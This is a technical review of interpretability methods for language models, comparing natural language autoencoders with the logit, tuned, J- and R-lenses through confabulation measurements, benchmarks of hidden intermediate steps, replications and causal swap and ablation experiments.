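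*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia et al., 2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each description into claims and checked each one against the source text. Depending on the NLA, the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. One passage gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

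An unsupported claim may still be true, because the check would also reject a correct report of something the model had inferred but the text didn't state. This can hardly explain invented names, though. The same descriptions were still informative enough that a model that saw only a description could pick the passage's true continuation from ten options about 97% to 99% of the time.

More training may not fix the problem. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, a combined index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose as reconstruction improved (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96). In Anthropic's Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

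The forum post describes a harsher test on Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained one NLA normally and started another on guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. The normal NLA explained 70% of the variance, and the plausible share of its claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. The NLA started on false guesses explained 68%, and 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Much of the reconstruction may depend on a small part of the text. Even the false guesses usually quoted the passage's last token correctly, and an NLA started on only the guesses' final paragraphs, which describe that token, explained 67% of the variance.

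### Why rebuilding the vector is not enough

Suppose a verbalizer writes "spider" for spider vectors and "ant" for ant vectors, and a reconstructor turns each word back into the right vector. If we swap the two words in both parts, every vector is still reconstructed correctly, but every description is now false. The training error doesn't change because it compares only the original and reconstructed vectors. Starting from Claude's guesses makes a complete swap unlikely, but smaller errors can survive for the same reason. For example, if the verbalizer names one particular king whenever a text is about his dynasty, the reconstructor can learn to treat the name as a sign of the dynasty.

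Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to identify a vector without correctly explaining it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one released NLA, using its reconstructor to score descriptions. The vector's own description scored higher than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it scored higher than copies with one claim changed to something false only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases, that is about 1.5 standard errors above chance. Denamganaï also treats the NLA's original description as true, so some of these comparisons may have been between two false descriptions.

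Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time. On average, removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the effect was too noisy to verify individual claims.

The training error can also fail to reward a true statement. In an example from Lek and colleagues, a vector is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out half of these, but the remaining two average to (0, 0), so any guess of length 1 still has an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no description. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor removes noise from a corrupted copy of the vector, a task in which "horizontal" does help. Flow-NLA slowed the growth of unsupported claims, but its reward doesn't involve comparing claims with the source text either.

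Good reconstruction also does not show that the model uses what the NLA describes. In the earlier example of a layer with two numbers, a and b, the later layers did not use a. A perfect NLA would still have to describe a, because it has to rebuild the whole vector.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also intervened on the model's activations. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the NLA's description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, rebuilt a vector from both the original and edited versions, and added the difference to Claude's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

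That edit might have worked by making the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Editing the description from "rewarded" to "penalized" made Claude choose odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did, so the edited content evidently affected the choice. Šekrst and Geld object that Claude may have responded as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized, so the result doesn't show that the original state was a belief about rewards. A successful edit also doesn't test the description's other claims.

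### Decoding a different vector

A simple control is to change the vector and keep everything else the same. If the output doesn't change, it came from the decoder or its prompt. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) does this for a method that ranks candidate phrases, swapping the vector while keeping the candidates fixed.

Lek and colleagues compared descriptions of near-identical passages, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". After a few hundred training steps, a model answering questions about a passage assigned roughly 3 to 11 times as much probability to the correct answer when given the matching description as when given the other one. NLA descriptions therefore depend on the particular vector, even though they contain many invented details.

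Taboo models provide another control, because the secret word rarely appears in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs trained only on the original models to twelve Taboo copies, and the descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. A decoder could still infer "moon" from a hint about tides. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reduced this risk by subtracting the original model's vectors from the Taboo model's before decoding. They recovered the word for most of the Taboo models.

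Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model holds but cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or an essayist's native language. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it did better with NLA descriptions of its own vectors than with the text itself. Recovering the text from the vectors would not explain this, because Qwen did worse when given the text. However, the verbalizer is a separately trained model and may have inferred some of these traits itself.

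Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded true claims about the text for a short time at the end of training, which made the descriptions more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

None of their changes helped much in determining whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which is a question closer to practical use. They suggest the vectors may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. They also cite a separate test of whether editing a prompt would change a model's behavior, in which NLAs and several other methods did no better than reading the transcript alone.

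## Which lens finds known intermediate steps

A fair comparison of lenses needs prompts for which the researcher already knows what a good readout would contain. For example, a question about the color of the fourth planet from the sun has "Mars" as its intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens on prompts like this, and the J-lens did best. It did worst when they measured how well each lens predicts the model's next token.

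### Six sets of prompts

The comparison uses six sets of prompts, each with an unstated intermediate step that Gurnee and colleagues knew in advance. The table gives an example of each kind. Five of the examples come from the post *R-lens*, which reports similar tests, and the arithmetic example is only an illustration.

| Set | Example | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| Multihop | "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" | "Mars" |
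| Multilingual | "The opposite of 'big' is", in Spanish | "small", in English |
| Order of operations | 3² − 2 | "nine" |
| Association | Strangers whisper and point whenever a woman buys groceries | "fame" |
| Typo | "our favorite resturant" | "restaurant" |
| Poetry | The first line of a couplet, ending in "fog" | "dog", a possible rhyme |

For each prompt, Gurnee and colleagues picked one token position and applied all three lenses there. A lens recovers an intermediate step at k if it ranks that step's word among its top k tokens at any layer, and pass@k is the fraction of intermediate steps it recovers. Each lens's overall score is the area under the curve of pass@k against log k, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the correct word first scores 1.

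Suppose k runs from 1 to 100. An intermediate whose best rank at any layer is 1 contributes 1 to the average, one with a best rank of 10 contributes 0.5, and one with a best rank of 100 contributes 0. Moving an intermediate's best rank from 100 to 10 therefore raises the average as much as moving it from 10 to 1.

The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multihop and association but large on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and on association and poetry it recovered almost nothing.

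These scores count a hit if the correct word appears anywhere in the lists, which could contain 500 different words (ten tokens at each of 50 layers). The comparison is fair because all three lenses produce equally long lists. But someone who doesn't already know the intermediate step has to pick it out from the other words, and pass@k doesn't measure how hard that is.

The six sets are also easy in that every intermediate is a single token. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues used 126 multihop prompts with intermediates of one to four tokens. The J-lens did well on single tokens but much worse as the intermediate got longer, and averaging its scores over a word's tokens didn't help. The template lens, which has one direction for each whole word, did about equally well at every length, but it predicted the output less reliably. Even at the final layer, its top ten included the model's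 next word only 67% of the time, counting only words in the lens's vocabulary.

### "Red" from layer 38

The readouts for the Mars question show how the tuned lens performs worse. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens's top token was first "color", then "Mars" and then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but only in the upper layers. The tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38 out of 100 onward. At some layers "Mars" appeared further down its list, below predictions of the output.

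The same thing happened on other prompts. For a protein sequence, the tuned lens returned the next letter of the sequence, while the J-lens returned a series of relevant concepts. For a poem and for a face drawn in text characters, the tuned lens returned whitespace. This helps explain its near-zero scores on poetry and association, where the lens is applied at a line break or a period and the next token has little to do with the intermediate step.

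Gurnee and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, so the prompts can't show how common it is. In a comparison on ordinary text, the readouts of the logit lens and the J-lens became steadily more alike between layers 62 and 92, while those of the tuned lens remained far from both. We would expect this if the tuned lens keeps predicting the model's output, as its training encourages.

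Another possible explanation is that Sonnet had already retrieved "red" by layer 38 and the other two lenses failed to decode it. The readouts alone don't rule this out, and testing it would require changing the vectors and seeing what happens to the answer.

Below about layer 33, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from a constant that is the same for every prompt. For the same token, the two lenses' directions had a cosine similarity of around 0.9, so the trained matrix changed the directions very little. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant, the KL divergence between the two readouts fell almost to zero.

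They conclude that the lens is "ignoring the input" there. Strictly speaking, its readout still depends on the prompt, but only in the way the logit lens's readout does.

### The ranking reverses for the next token

Gurnee and colleagues then scored the lenses on agreement with the model's own next-token distribution, which is what the tuned lens is trained for.

| Measure | Best | Second | Worst |
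|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the unspoken intermediate | J-lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
| Agreeing with the model's next token | Tuned lens | Logit lens | J-lens |

The tuned lens was the best predictor at every depth. The J-lens had a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network.

The two measures conflict because the six sets exclude any intermediate that is also the predicted output, so a lens can't rank both the intermediate and the output first. For example, if a layer holds "Mars" and the model goes on to answer "red", a lens that ranks "Mars" first recovers the intermediate but gets the next token wrong. It could still rank "red" near the top.

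Belrose and colleagues found in 2023 that the tuned lens was "more predictive, reliable and unbiased" than the logit lens. They measured how well a middle layer can be made to predict the output, so their result doesn't conflict with the J-lens being better at finding known intermediate steps.

Gurnee and colleagues call the J-lens's poor agreement with the next token "a feature rather than a defect". That is reasonable, but only because the J-lens also finds the intermediate steps, since a lens that returned random words would agree poorly with the next token too.

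How a test combines scores across layers can also affect the result. Gurnee and colleagues gave credit for finding the intermediate at any layer, whereas the R-lens post averaged its top-ten scores over layers. On the post's sushi prompt, both lenses find "Japan" and would get full credit under the first rule, but the R-lens finds it 12 layers earlier and would do better under the second. The post says that the J-lens usually finds the same concepts eventually, which makes the R-lens more useful for following a computation through the layers than for detecting whether a concept is present.

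### The J-lens on GPT-2

In the GPT-2 replication, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium, where the exception was a difference of one place at around rank 220. This seems to contradict Gurnee and colleagues' results. A coding error is unlikely, because the replication's slopes matched those measured by changing the vectors, and replacing its J-lens matrix with the identity gave exactly the logit lens.

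However, this test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 prompts. In the small model, the logit lens's median rank was between 1 and 43 at every layer, while the J-lens's was in the thousands at early layers. This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' earlier finding that the J-lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token, although the gap is strikingly large.

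A second test does count against the J-lens. It measured how much probability each lens gave to the actual tokens at the next five positions. The J-lens should have an advantage here, because its matrix averages effects on later positions as well as the current one. But at layer 9 of GPT-2 small, its log-probability was 8 to 9 nats lower at every position. A gap of 8 nats means a probability about 3,000 times lower. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats at the first position to 7.3 at the fifth.

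Part of this gap may reflect overconfidence. Giving every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would give a loss of 10.8 nats per token. Even if the logit lens had a loss of only 3 nats five tokens ahead, which would be remarkably good, the J-lens's loss would still be at least 11. A lens can do worse than equal guessing only by putting most of its probability on the wrong tokens. Pass@k depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it might give a less extreme result.

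The fitting procedure also affected the J-lens's results. Leaving out the first 16 tokens of each text when computing the slopes improved its average rank at early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 improved it to 408. A twentyfold improvement from such a small change suggests that unusual vectors near the start of each text had distorted the average slopes, though the J-lens still lost the comparison at every layer. On Sonnet 4.5, however, leaving out early tokens made no meaningful difference.

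The biggest limitation is that neither GPT-2 test involved an intermediate step that the model computes but doesn't output. The replication shows that the J-lens predicts GPT-2's text poorly, both immediately and a few tokens ahead. It doesn't test whether the J-lens would find "Mars" if GPT-2 had computed it as an intermediate step. GPT-2 is also an unusually favorable model for the logit lens, which first succeeded on it.

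### How common tokens inflate a score

The GPT-2 replication also found that a lens can get a good rank score without extracting anything from the prompt. GPT-2's final normalization adds a learned constant to the vector, which gives each token a fixed bonus when the vector is decoded. The bonus had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. Both lenses use the model's decoding step, so both add this bonus.

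At the earliest layer, subtracting this bonus worsened the logit lens's median rank for the model's next token from 43 to 910, so much of its apparent skill there had come from favoring common tokens. The J-lens's median rank fell from 2,759 to 40,992, which is worse than the median of about 25,000 that a random ordering of the vocabulary would give. The J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers.

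A simplified version of the J-lens scored misleadingly well by returning nearly the same list of tokens every time. The replication kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the lens's matrix, and this version beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. Across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ever came first, and all were filler such as commas and spaces. The lens scored well because these tokens are often close to the top of the model's own predictions. The remaining matrix entries came from two dimensions where GPT-2's vectors are known to be unusually large.

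This kind of bias would hurt a lens on Gurnee and colleagues' six sets, where the target is a word like "Mars" and every comma in the lens's list takes a place that the target could have had. A different bias could help a lens on these sets, because one that lists several planets whenever the prompt mentions one would often include the right planet by luck. Subtracting the score for a related wrong answer, such as "Jupiter", would correct for this, as it did in the test with dogs and cats.

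### Tests by other researchers

So far, each new lens, including the tuned lens, J-lens, R-lens and J++ lens, has done best in tests run by its own inventors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey tested the J++ lens against the J-lens and R-lens. In *the logit lens zoo*, a guide to the many variants, mischief (2026) points readers to WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for lenses meant to read the concepts a model is reasoning with.

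Gurnee and colleagues published their prompts, so other people can repeat the main comparison. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online guide, repeats it on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model with 24 layers. The chapter computes a J-lens from 100 Wikipedia texts, which took about 11 hours on a laptop, and compares it with the logit lens using the same kind of area under the pass@k curve.

| Set | J-lens | Logit lens |
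|---|---|---|
| Typo | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Multihop | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Multilingual | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Association | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The J-lens again outscored the logit lens on all six sets. On multihop it scored about twice as high, a larger lead than Gurnee and colleagues describe for Claude. The scores on association and poetry are too low for its lead there to mean much. A model this small may never have worked out "fame" or planned a rhyme, in which case neither lens had anything to find. The R-lens post partly avoided this ambiguity by keeping only the multihop and multilingual questions that each model answered correctly.

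The advantage also depended heavily on depth. The J-lens ranked the intermediate step higher than the logit lens did in about 60% of cases at layer 17, but in only 16% in the early layers. Because the score uses each lens's best layer, it doesn't show where the J-lens did no better. The rerun did not include the tuned lens, so it doesn't confirm that the tuned lens ranks last.

The guide's main example shows why individual readouts should be interpreted carefully. The prompt is French for "The season after summer is", and the J-lens ranks the English word "season" second at layer 16, while the logit lens leaves it below rank 999. The lenses do differ here, but "season" is only a translation of a word in the prompt. "Autumn", the correct answer, peaks at rank 9 at layer 20, so someone who saw only the middle layers might expect a correct answer. The model instead gives "année" ("year") a probability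 of 67% and "automne" ("autumn") only 2.3%.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the same two lenses on Minerva-7B, using the same layers, positions and cutoffs for both. It looked for suppressed tokens, which appear in the model's internal readouts but not in its answer. The J-lens found more at every depth, but the largest gap was only 25 to 21, between 61% and 94% of the way through the model. Even if the lenses disagreed on only those four cases, all four would favor the J-lens by chance one time in sixteen.

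The results on Qwen and Minerva suggest that the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens extends beyond Claude. They also make it less likely that size alone explains the failure on GPT-2, since Qwen3.5-0.8B is only a little over twice as large as GPT-2 medium. The post *small models have a global workspace* argues that modern pretraining matters more than size for whether a model has the kind of content the J-lens is designed to read. But the GPT-2 replication and the Qwen rerun used different models and different measures, so either difference could explain the opposite results. Running the six prompt sets on GPT-2 and the future-token test on Qwen would separate the effect of the model from that of the measure.

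## Whether the model uses what a lens reads

Testing whether a model uses what a lens reads requires changing the vector that the lens decodes. Belrose and colleagues did this for the tuned lens, and Gurnee and colleagues for the J-lens. For many particular concepts and tasks, their experiments support the claim that the model uses what the lens reads, but Gurnee and colleagues also found information that a model uses and the J-lens doesn't show.

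### Ablation and the tuned lens's own tests

Ablation removes a direction v, a vector of length 1, from a layer's vector h. The dot product h · v measures how much of the direction h contains, and subtracting that multiple of v leaves none:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

If v is (1, 0) and h is (3, 1), the dot product is 3 and ablation leaves (0, 1).

Setting the amount to zero can create a state that the model never reaches by itself. Suppose one entry of the vector is about 10 on every text, and the later layers use it as a constant. The entry carries no information about the prompt, but setting it to 0 could badly distort the output, and an experimenter might conclude that it held important information. Belrose and colleagues therefore set the amount to its average over a dataset. Here that average is about 10, so the ablation correctly changes almost nothing.

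They used this mean ablation to check whether the tuned lens and the model depend on the same directions. Their method, causal basis extraction, uses only the lens to search for the direction whose ablation changes the lens's output most, measured by average KL divergence. It then searches for the most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Afterwards, they ablated each direction in the model, at every position, and measured how much the model's output changed.

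At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its influence on the model. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. This is reassuring because a lens that reads content the model ignores would produce such directions, as in the earlier example where the lens reads *a* but the model uses only *b*.

The reverse mismatch did occur, since even directions that barely affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. These effects are small, but they mean that the model's output depends on some content that has almost no effect on the lens.

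In a second test, Belrose and colleagues measured whether the lens and the model respond in the same way to changes in the vector. At each layer of Pythia 160M, they took the ten most influential directions and replaced the vector's content along them with content from another randomly chosen text. If this doubled the lens's probability for "dog", the model's probability for "dog" should rise too. They compared the changes in the lens's and the model's predictions using a cosine similarity that gives rare tokens less weight. The changes were more alike in later layers, and somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. Because the replacement content came from real text, the altered vectors were probably closer to ones the model normally produces than zeroed vectors would be.

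Both tests concern the model's output, so a lens can pass them and still be wrong about what a layer holds. In the earlier toy model, the middle layer held "Mars" but the tuned lens returned "red". Removing the Mars direction would lower "red" in both the readout and the model's answer. The lens would therefore pass both tests, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the model had already computed the color by the middle layer.

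### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

For an intermediate step, a swap is a better test than ablation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues swap the J-lens vectors of individual tokens in three steps:

1. Write the layer's vector as an amount of "spider", plus an amount of "ant", plus a remainder at right angles to both.
2. Exchange the two amounts.
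3. Add everything back together, with the remainder unchanged, and let the model continue.

For example, let the direction for "spider" be (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the layer's vector be (3.6, 0.8, 5). This vector is 3 times "spider" plus 1 times "ant" plus a remainder of (0, 0, 5). Swapping the two amounts gives 1 times "spider" plus 3 times "ant" plus the same remainder, which is (2.8, 2.4, 5). Dot products would give the wrong amounts because the two directions overlap; the original vector's dot product with "ant" is 2.8, although the amount of "ant" in it is only 1.

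Gurnee and colleagues made the swap at every token position. The table shows four of their examples.

| Prompt | Swap | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of legs on the animal that spins webs | "spider" for "ant" | "8" | "6" |
| The second line of a couplet, after "The soldier marched into the night," | "fight" for "light" | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
| The opposite of "small", asked in Chinese | English "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" | Chinese for "big" | Chinese for "long" |
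| Choose A or B, where the last choice was A and had a happy outcome | Words for repeating for words for switching | "A" | "B" |

In each of these cases, the model does more than repeat the word that the researchers put in. A later step has to use "ant" to produce the number of legs. In the couplet, the first change is from "coming" to "morning", before the rhyme, so the model must have been using the planned rhyme to choose the word that leads up to it.

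Gurnee and colleagues then tried 50 factual prompts with one unspoken step, choosing each replacement concept at random from the same category as the original. They counted a swap as successful if the model's top output became the answer implied by the new concept. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are strong evidence that the models can compute with what the J-lens reads.

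Swaps are weaker evidence about how the model reaches its answer without intervention. A successful swap shows that inserting "ant" is enough to produce "6" in this setting. The model might also have a direct association from "spins webs" and "legs" to "8", which the swapped content overrides.

Swaps along J-lens directions changed the answer substantially more often than swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions on all three models. On these factual prompts, ablating the J-lens direction for the intermediate also changed the output about twice as much as ablating the other lenses' directions. The swap result is more informative because J-lens directions come from measured effects on the output. Ablating them should therefore have a large effect, but not necessarily the one that the concept predicts.

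### Ruling out a hidden answer

The swap could change the output to "6" even if the model never used "spider" as a step. If the "spider" direction contains a little of "8", and the "ant" direction a little of "6", then exchanging them also exchanges the answers.

Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediates ("spider" and "ant") with swapping the answers ("8" and "6") at different depths. If the intermediate swap worked only through a hidden answer, both swaps should take effect at the same layers. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent across prompts, which is what we would expect if the model uses the animal first and then works out the number of legs.

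Intermediate values appeared in a similar order when Opus 4.5 had to compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out the steps. In the J-lens readouts, "21" reached the top rank at around layer 71 of 100, "42" about eight layers later, and "49" only in the final layers. The team also copied internal states from one run of the model into another (activation patching) and found that each value affected the answer at the depths where the lens had shown it.

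### Inside and outside the J-space

These swaps use the lens's own directions, so they can't show how much of the model's representation of a concept the lens captures. To measure this, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each intermediate without using the lens. For "China", they averaged the model's vectors over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediates.

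They split each of these concept vectors into a part in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part was a combination of 25 J-lens vectors and typically explained 10 to 15% of the concept vector's variance. They then repeated the swaps on 90 prompts, using each part separately.

| What they swapped | Trials in which the predicted answer came first |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
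| The part of the concept vectors inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the J-space content held fixed | 6% |

The part outside the J-space could produce its 28% success rate in two ways. Later layers might use that part directly, or they might use it to recompute the concept and write the result into the J-space. Holding the concept's J-space content at its original values blocks the second route and lowers the success rate to 6%. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space part carries out the reasoning.

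I think this is mostly right, but the last row may exaggerate the effect. Holding the J-space content fixed keeps the original "China" in place at every layer while the other part of the vector represents, say, France. Some of the drop could therefore come from "China" overriding "France", even if later layers can use the other part when nothing conflicts with it.

The difference was larger when the model only had to report a concept. The researchers asked it to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They scaled all the changes to the same size. Swapping the inside part put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part.

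A low success rate on these tasks doesn't make the outside part unimportant. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, over layer ranges of different lengths. They spared the vectors for words the model was about to say, so that the test would measure reasoning instead of the ability to output a word. With the longest range, accuracy on the two-step factual prompts dropped to almost zero. But the model could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before, and its predictions on ordinary text changed far less.

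The model became much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at translation, summarization, analogies and decoding a simple cipher. Its performance on math word problems dropped much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it could then keep intermediate results in the text.

The model can do many tasks with its most active J-lens content missing, so for those tasks it relies mostly on something the readout's top words don't describe. This makes it implausible that the readout covers the computation behind them.

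### A language the model represents but doesn't always use

Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" and "French" in an experiment with four kinds of task, including the two mentioned earlier, naming a passage's language and continuing the passage.

| Task | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | "Spanish" | "French" |
| Use the language to answer another question, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
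| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches languages, when it contains a French sentence | "Yes" | "Yes" |

Other questions of the second kind gave the same result. The model's answer for the word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and its answer for the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. Across eight passages, the answers to the first two tasks followed the swap in essentially every trial, and the answers to the other two were largely unaffected.

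The language's name appeared in the readouts at similar rates in all four tasks, so a claim that the model uses this information needs a separate test for each task, even when the passage is the same.

The experiment shows that continuing the passage doesn't depend on what the lens reads at the question. But the swap applied only to the question's tokens, so the model may have continued the text using "Spanish" content that attention brought in from the passage itself.

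Whether the model uses what a lens reads can also depend on the layer. In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used 63 items in which a sentence implied a concept without naming it. For example, a sentence could imply France by describing a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model then had to name either the country the sentence described or one it did not describe. The researchers ablated the "France" direction at two depths.

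Ablating the "France" direction in layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" in response to either question. Ablating it in layers 38 to 54 barely affected the model's ability to name France, but when the task was to name some other country, the probability of wrongly saying "France" rose about fivefold. Ablating a different country's direction by the same amount had a much smaller effect. The "France" direction in the earlier layers was apparently helping to suppress the word, so a readout of "France" could mean either that the model is about to say it or that the model is suppressing it.

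### A line length that stays out of the readout

Conversely, the model can use information that the lens doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model short passages broken into lines of roughly equal length. Continuing such a passage requires an estimate of how many characters fit on a line, although the model never outputs the number. They compared this task with answering two questions about the same text.

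| Task | Numbers in the readout | Answer before | Answer after changing forties to sixties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage with matching line breaks | None | Breaks at about the right column | Same breaks |
| State the line's length | At 20 positions | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | "F" | "S" |

These results are for one passage, but the pattern held across eleven. The model did all three tasks correctly in nearly every trial. The readouts contained almost no numbers during continuation, some when the model had to report the length, and the most when it had to use the length to find a letter.

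The lack of effect in the first row is weaker evidence than it seems, because swapping the amounts of two directions changes almost nothing if the vector contains almost none of either. The stronger evidence is that the model broke its lines at about the right place while the J-lens showed no numbers. The model must have been using the length, or something equivalent, in a form that the lens doesn't decode. Garcia's counting experiment showed how this can happen, since Qwen3-8B stored its count along directions almost at right angles to those of the digits.

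This is a direct counterexample to coverage claims. The lens did not show the line's length during the first task, even though the model was using it, but did show that number when the question required it. So even if a lens can find a concept on one set of prompts, its failure to show the concept on another set doesn't establish that the concept is absent, even when the text is identical.

Tense is another case like line length. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the next word of a passage set in the past, the model answered in the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the readout. It did appear when they asked when the events took place. In a separate test, they removed the J-space part from a probe for tense. The resulting probe responded strongly to past-tense sentences, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list.

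Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on these findings, and their responses appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Dehaene and Naccache, who study consciousness in the brain, interpret the line-length result as the same information passing from an automatic process to an accessible one when a task requires it. Gurnee and colleagues draw a similar distinction between automatic and flexible computation, but say they can't predict which kind a new task will involve. Researchers therefore have to test each task to find out whether the lens covers it.

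### Why many swaps fail

The success rates so far come from prompts with an intermediate step that suits the lens. Gurnee and colleagues had less success in a broader test. They took four kinds of concept (countries, months, animals and number words) and asked four questions about each. For France, the questions included its capital, language and continent. They then swapped in another concept of the same kind, using the same swap for every question.

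Only 76 of the 192 swaps succeeded. Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials and number swaps in none, with months and animals in between. After a failed swap, the model usually still gave the correct answer for the original concept.

Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens direction. Gurnee and colleagues suggest two explanations for the failures with numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them inside the J-space along directions that don't match the lens's directions for number words. The first would make it false that the model uses what the lens reads for these numbers, while the second would mean only that the lens has a poor direction for something the model does use.

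Doubling the amounts that the swap subtracts and adds raised the number of successes to 101, so some of the original swaps were apparently too weak. But stronger changes bring back the problem of unnatural states. In the spider example, doubling would leave −1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", amounts that the model might never produce on any text. If the model then answers "6", this shows how it uses an exaggerated amount of "ant", which may differ from how it uses an ordinary amount.

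Long words cause further failures. When the model was asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the first-token J-lens vectors of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" did not change its answer, but swapping the template lens's whole-word directions changed it from "Russian" to "German". The model was using the composer's identity, but the J-lens had no suitable direction for it.

A failed swap is therefore weak evidence against the claim that the model uses what the lens reads. The claim is hard to refute because a supporter can always say that the swap was too weak or the direction inexact. One reasonable safeguard is to set the direction and strength on prompts where the answer is known, keep them unchanged on new prompts, and count failures there against the claim.

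### An independent replication on Qwen

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the review that includes the Qwen 3.6 27B replication discussed earlier. He worked on it with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, using an advance draft from Anthropic. They had to write new prompts suited to a weaker model. For the causal tests, they measured how much a swap raised the probability of the new correct answer and compared swapping the intermediate with swapping the answer directly.

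The results were mixed:

- Multilingual prompts replicated in both the readouts and the swaps, so English intermediates do seem to affect Qwen's answers in other languages.
- The typo prompts also replicated. On the association prompts the scores looked poor, but Nanda counts them as a success because the test accepted only one word as correct and related words ranked well above others.
- Swapping the item that the model was about to name had a weak but positive effect.
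- Poetry and arithmetic failed to replicate, which Nanda attributes to possible mistakes in the replication or to Qwen's lesser abilities.
- On two-step factual prompts, swapping the intermediate had some effect, but swapping the answer always did better.

The last result matters most for the spider example. Nanda explains it with a prompt that asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne. The direction for "France" might be roughly "French" plus "country", and the direction for "Paris" roughly "French" plus "capital". A model could pick up "French" from "champagne" and "capital" from the question, and add them to get "Paris" in a single step. Swapping the "France" direction for the "China" direction would replace "French" with "Chinese" and change the answer to "Beijing", even though the model never used France as an intermediate step.

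In that case, swapping the countries and swapping the capitals should work about equally well, as they did on some of the Qwen prompts that Nanda examined. On Claude, the intermediate swap worked at earlier layers than the answer swap, so Nanda doubts that this explanation holds there. Qwen could still be using a real intermediate step. In the last layers, the answer's direction feeds almost straight into the output, so swapping it could work better even if the model had used the country earlier. But because of the Qwen result, the best evidence for two-step recall still comes from Anthropic's experiments on its own models.

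Nanda nevertheless finds most of the other interventions on Claude convincing, especially the one on the choice between A and B. The readout at the end of that prompt is the name of a strategy, not the next token or the answer, and changing the strategy changes the choice. Nanda could not think of a good alternative explanation.

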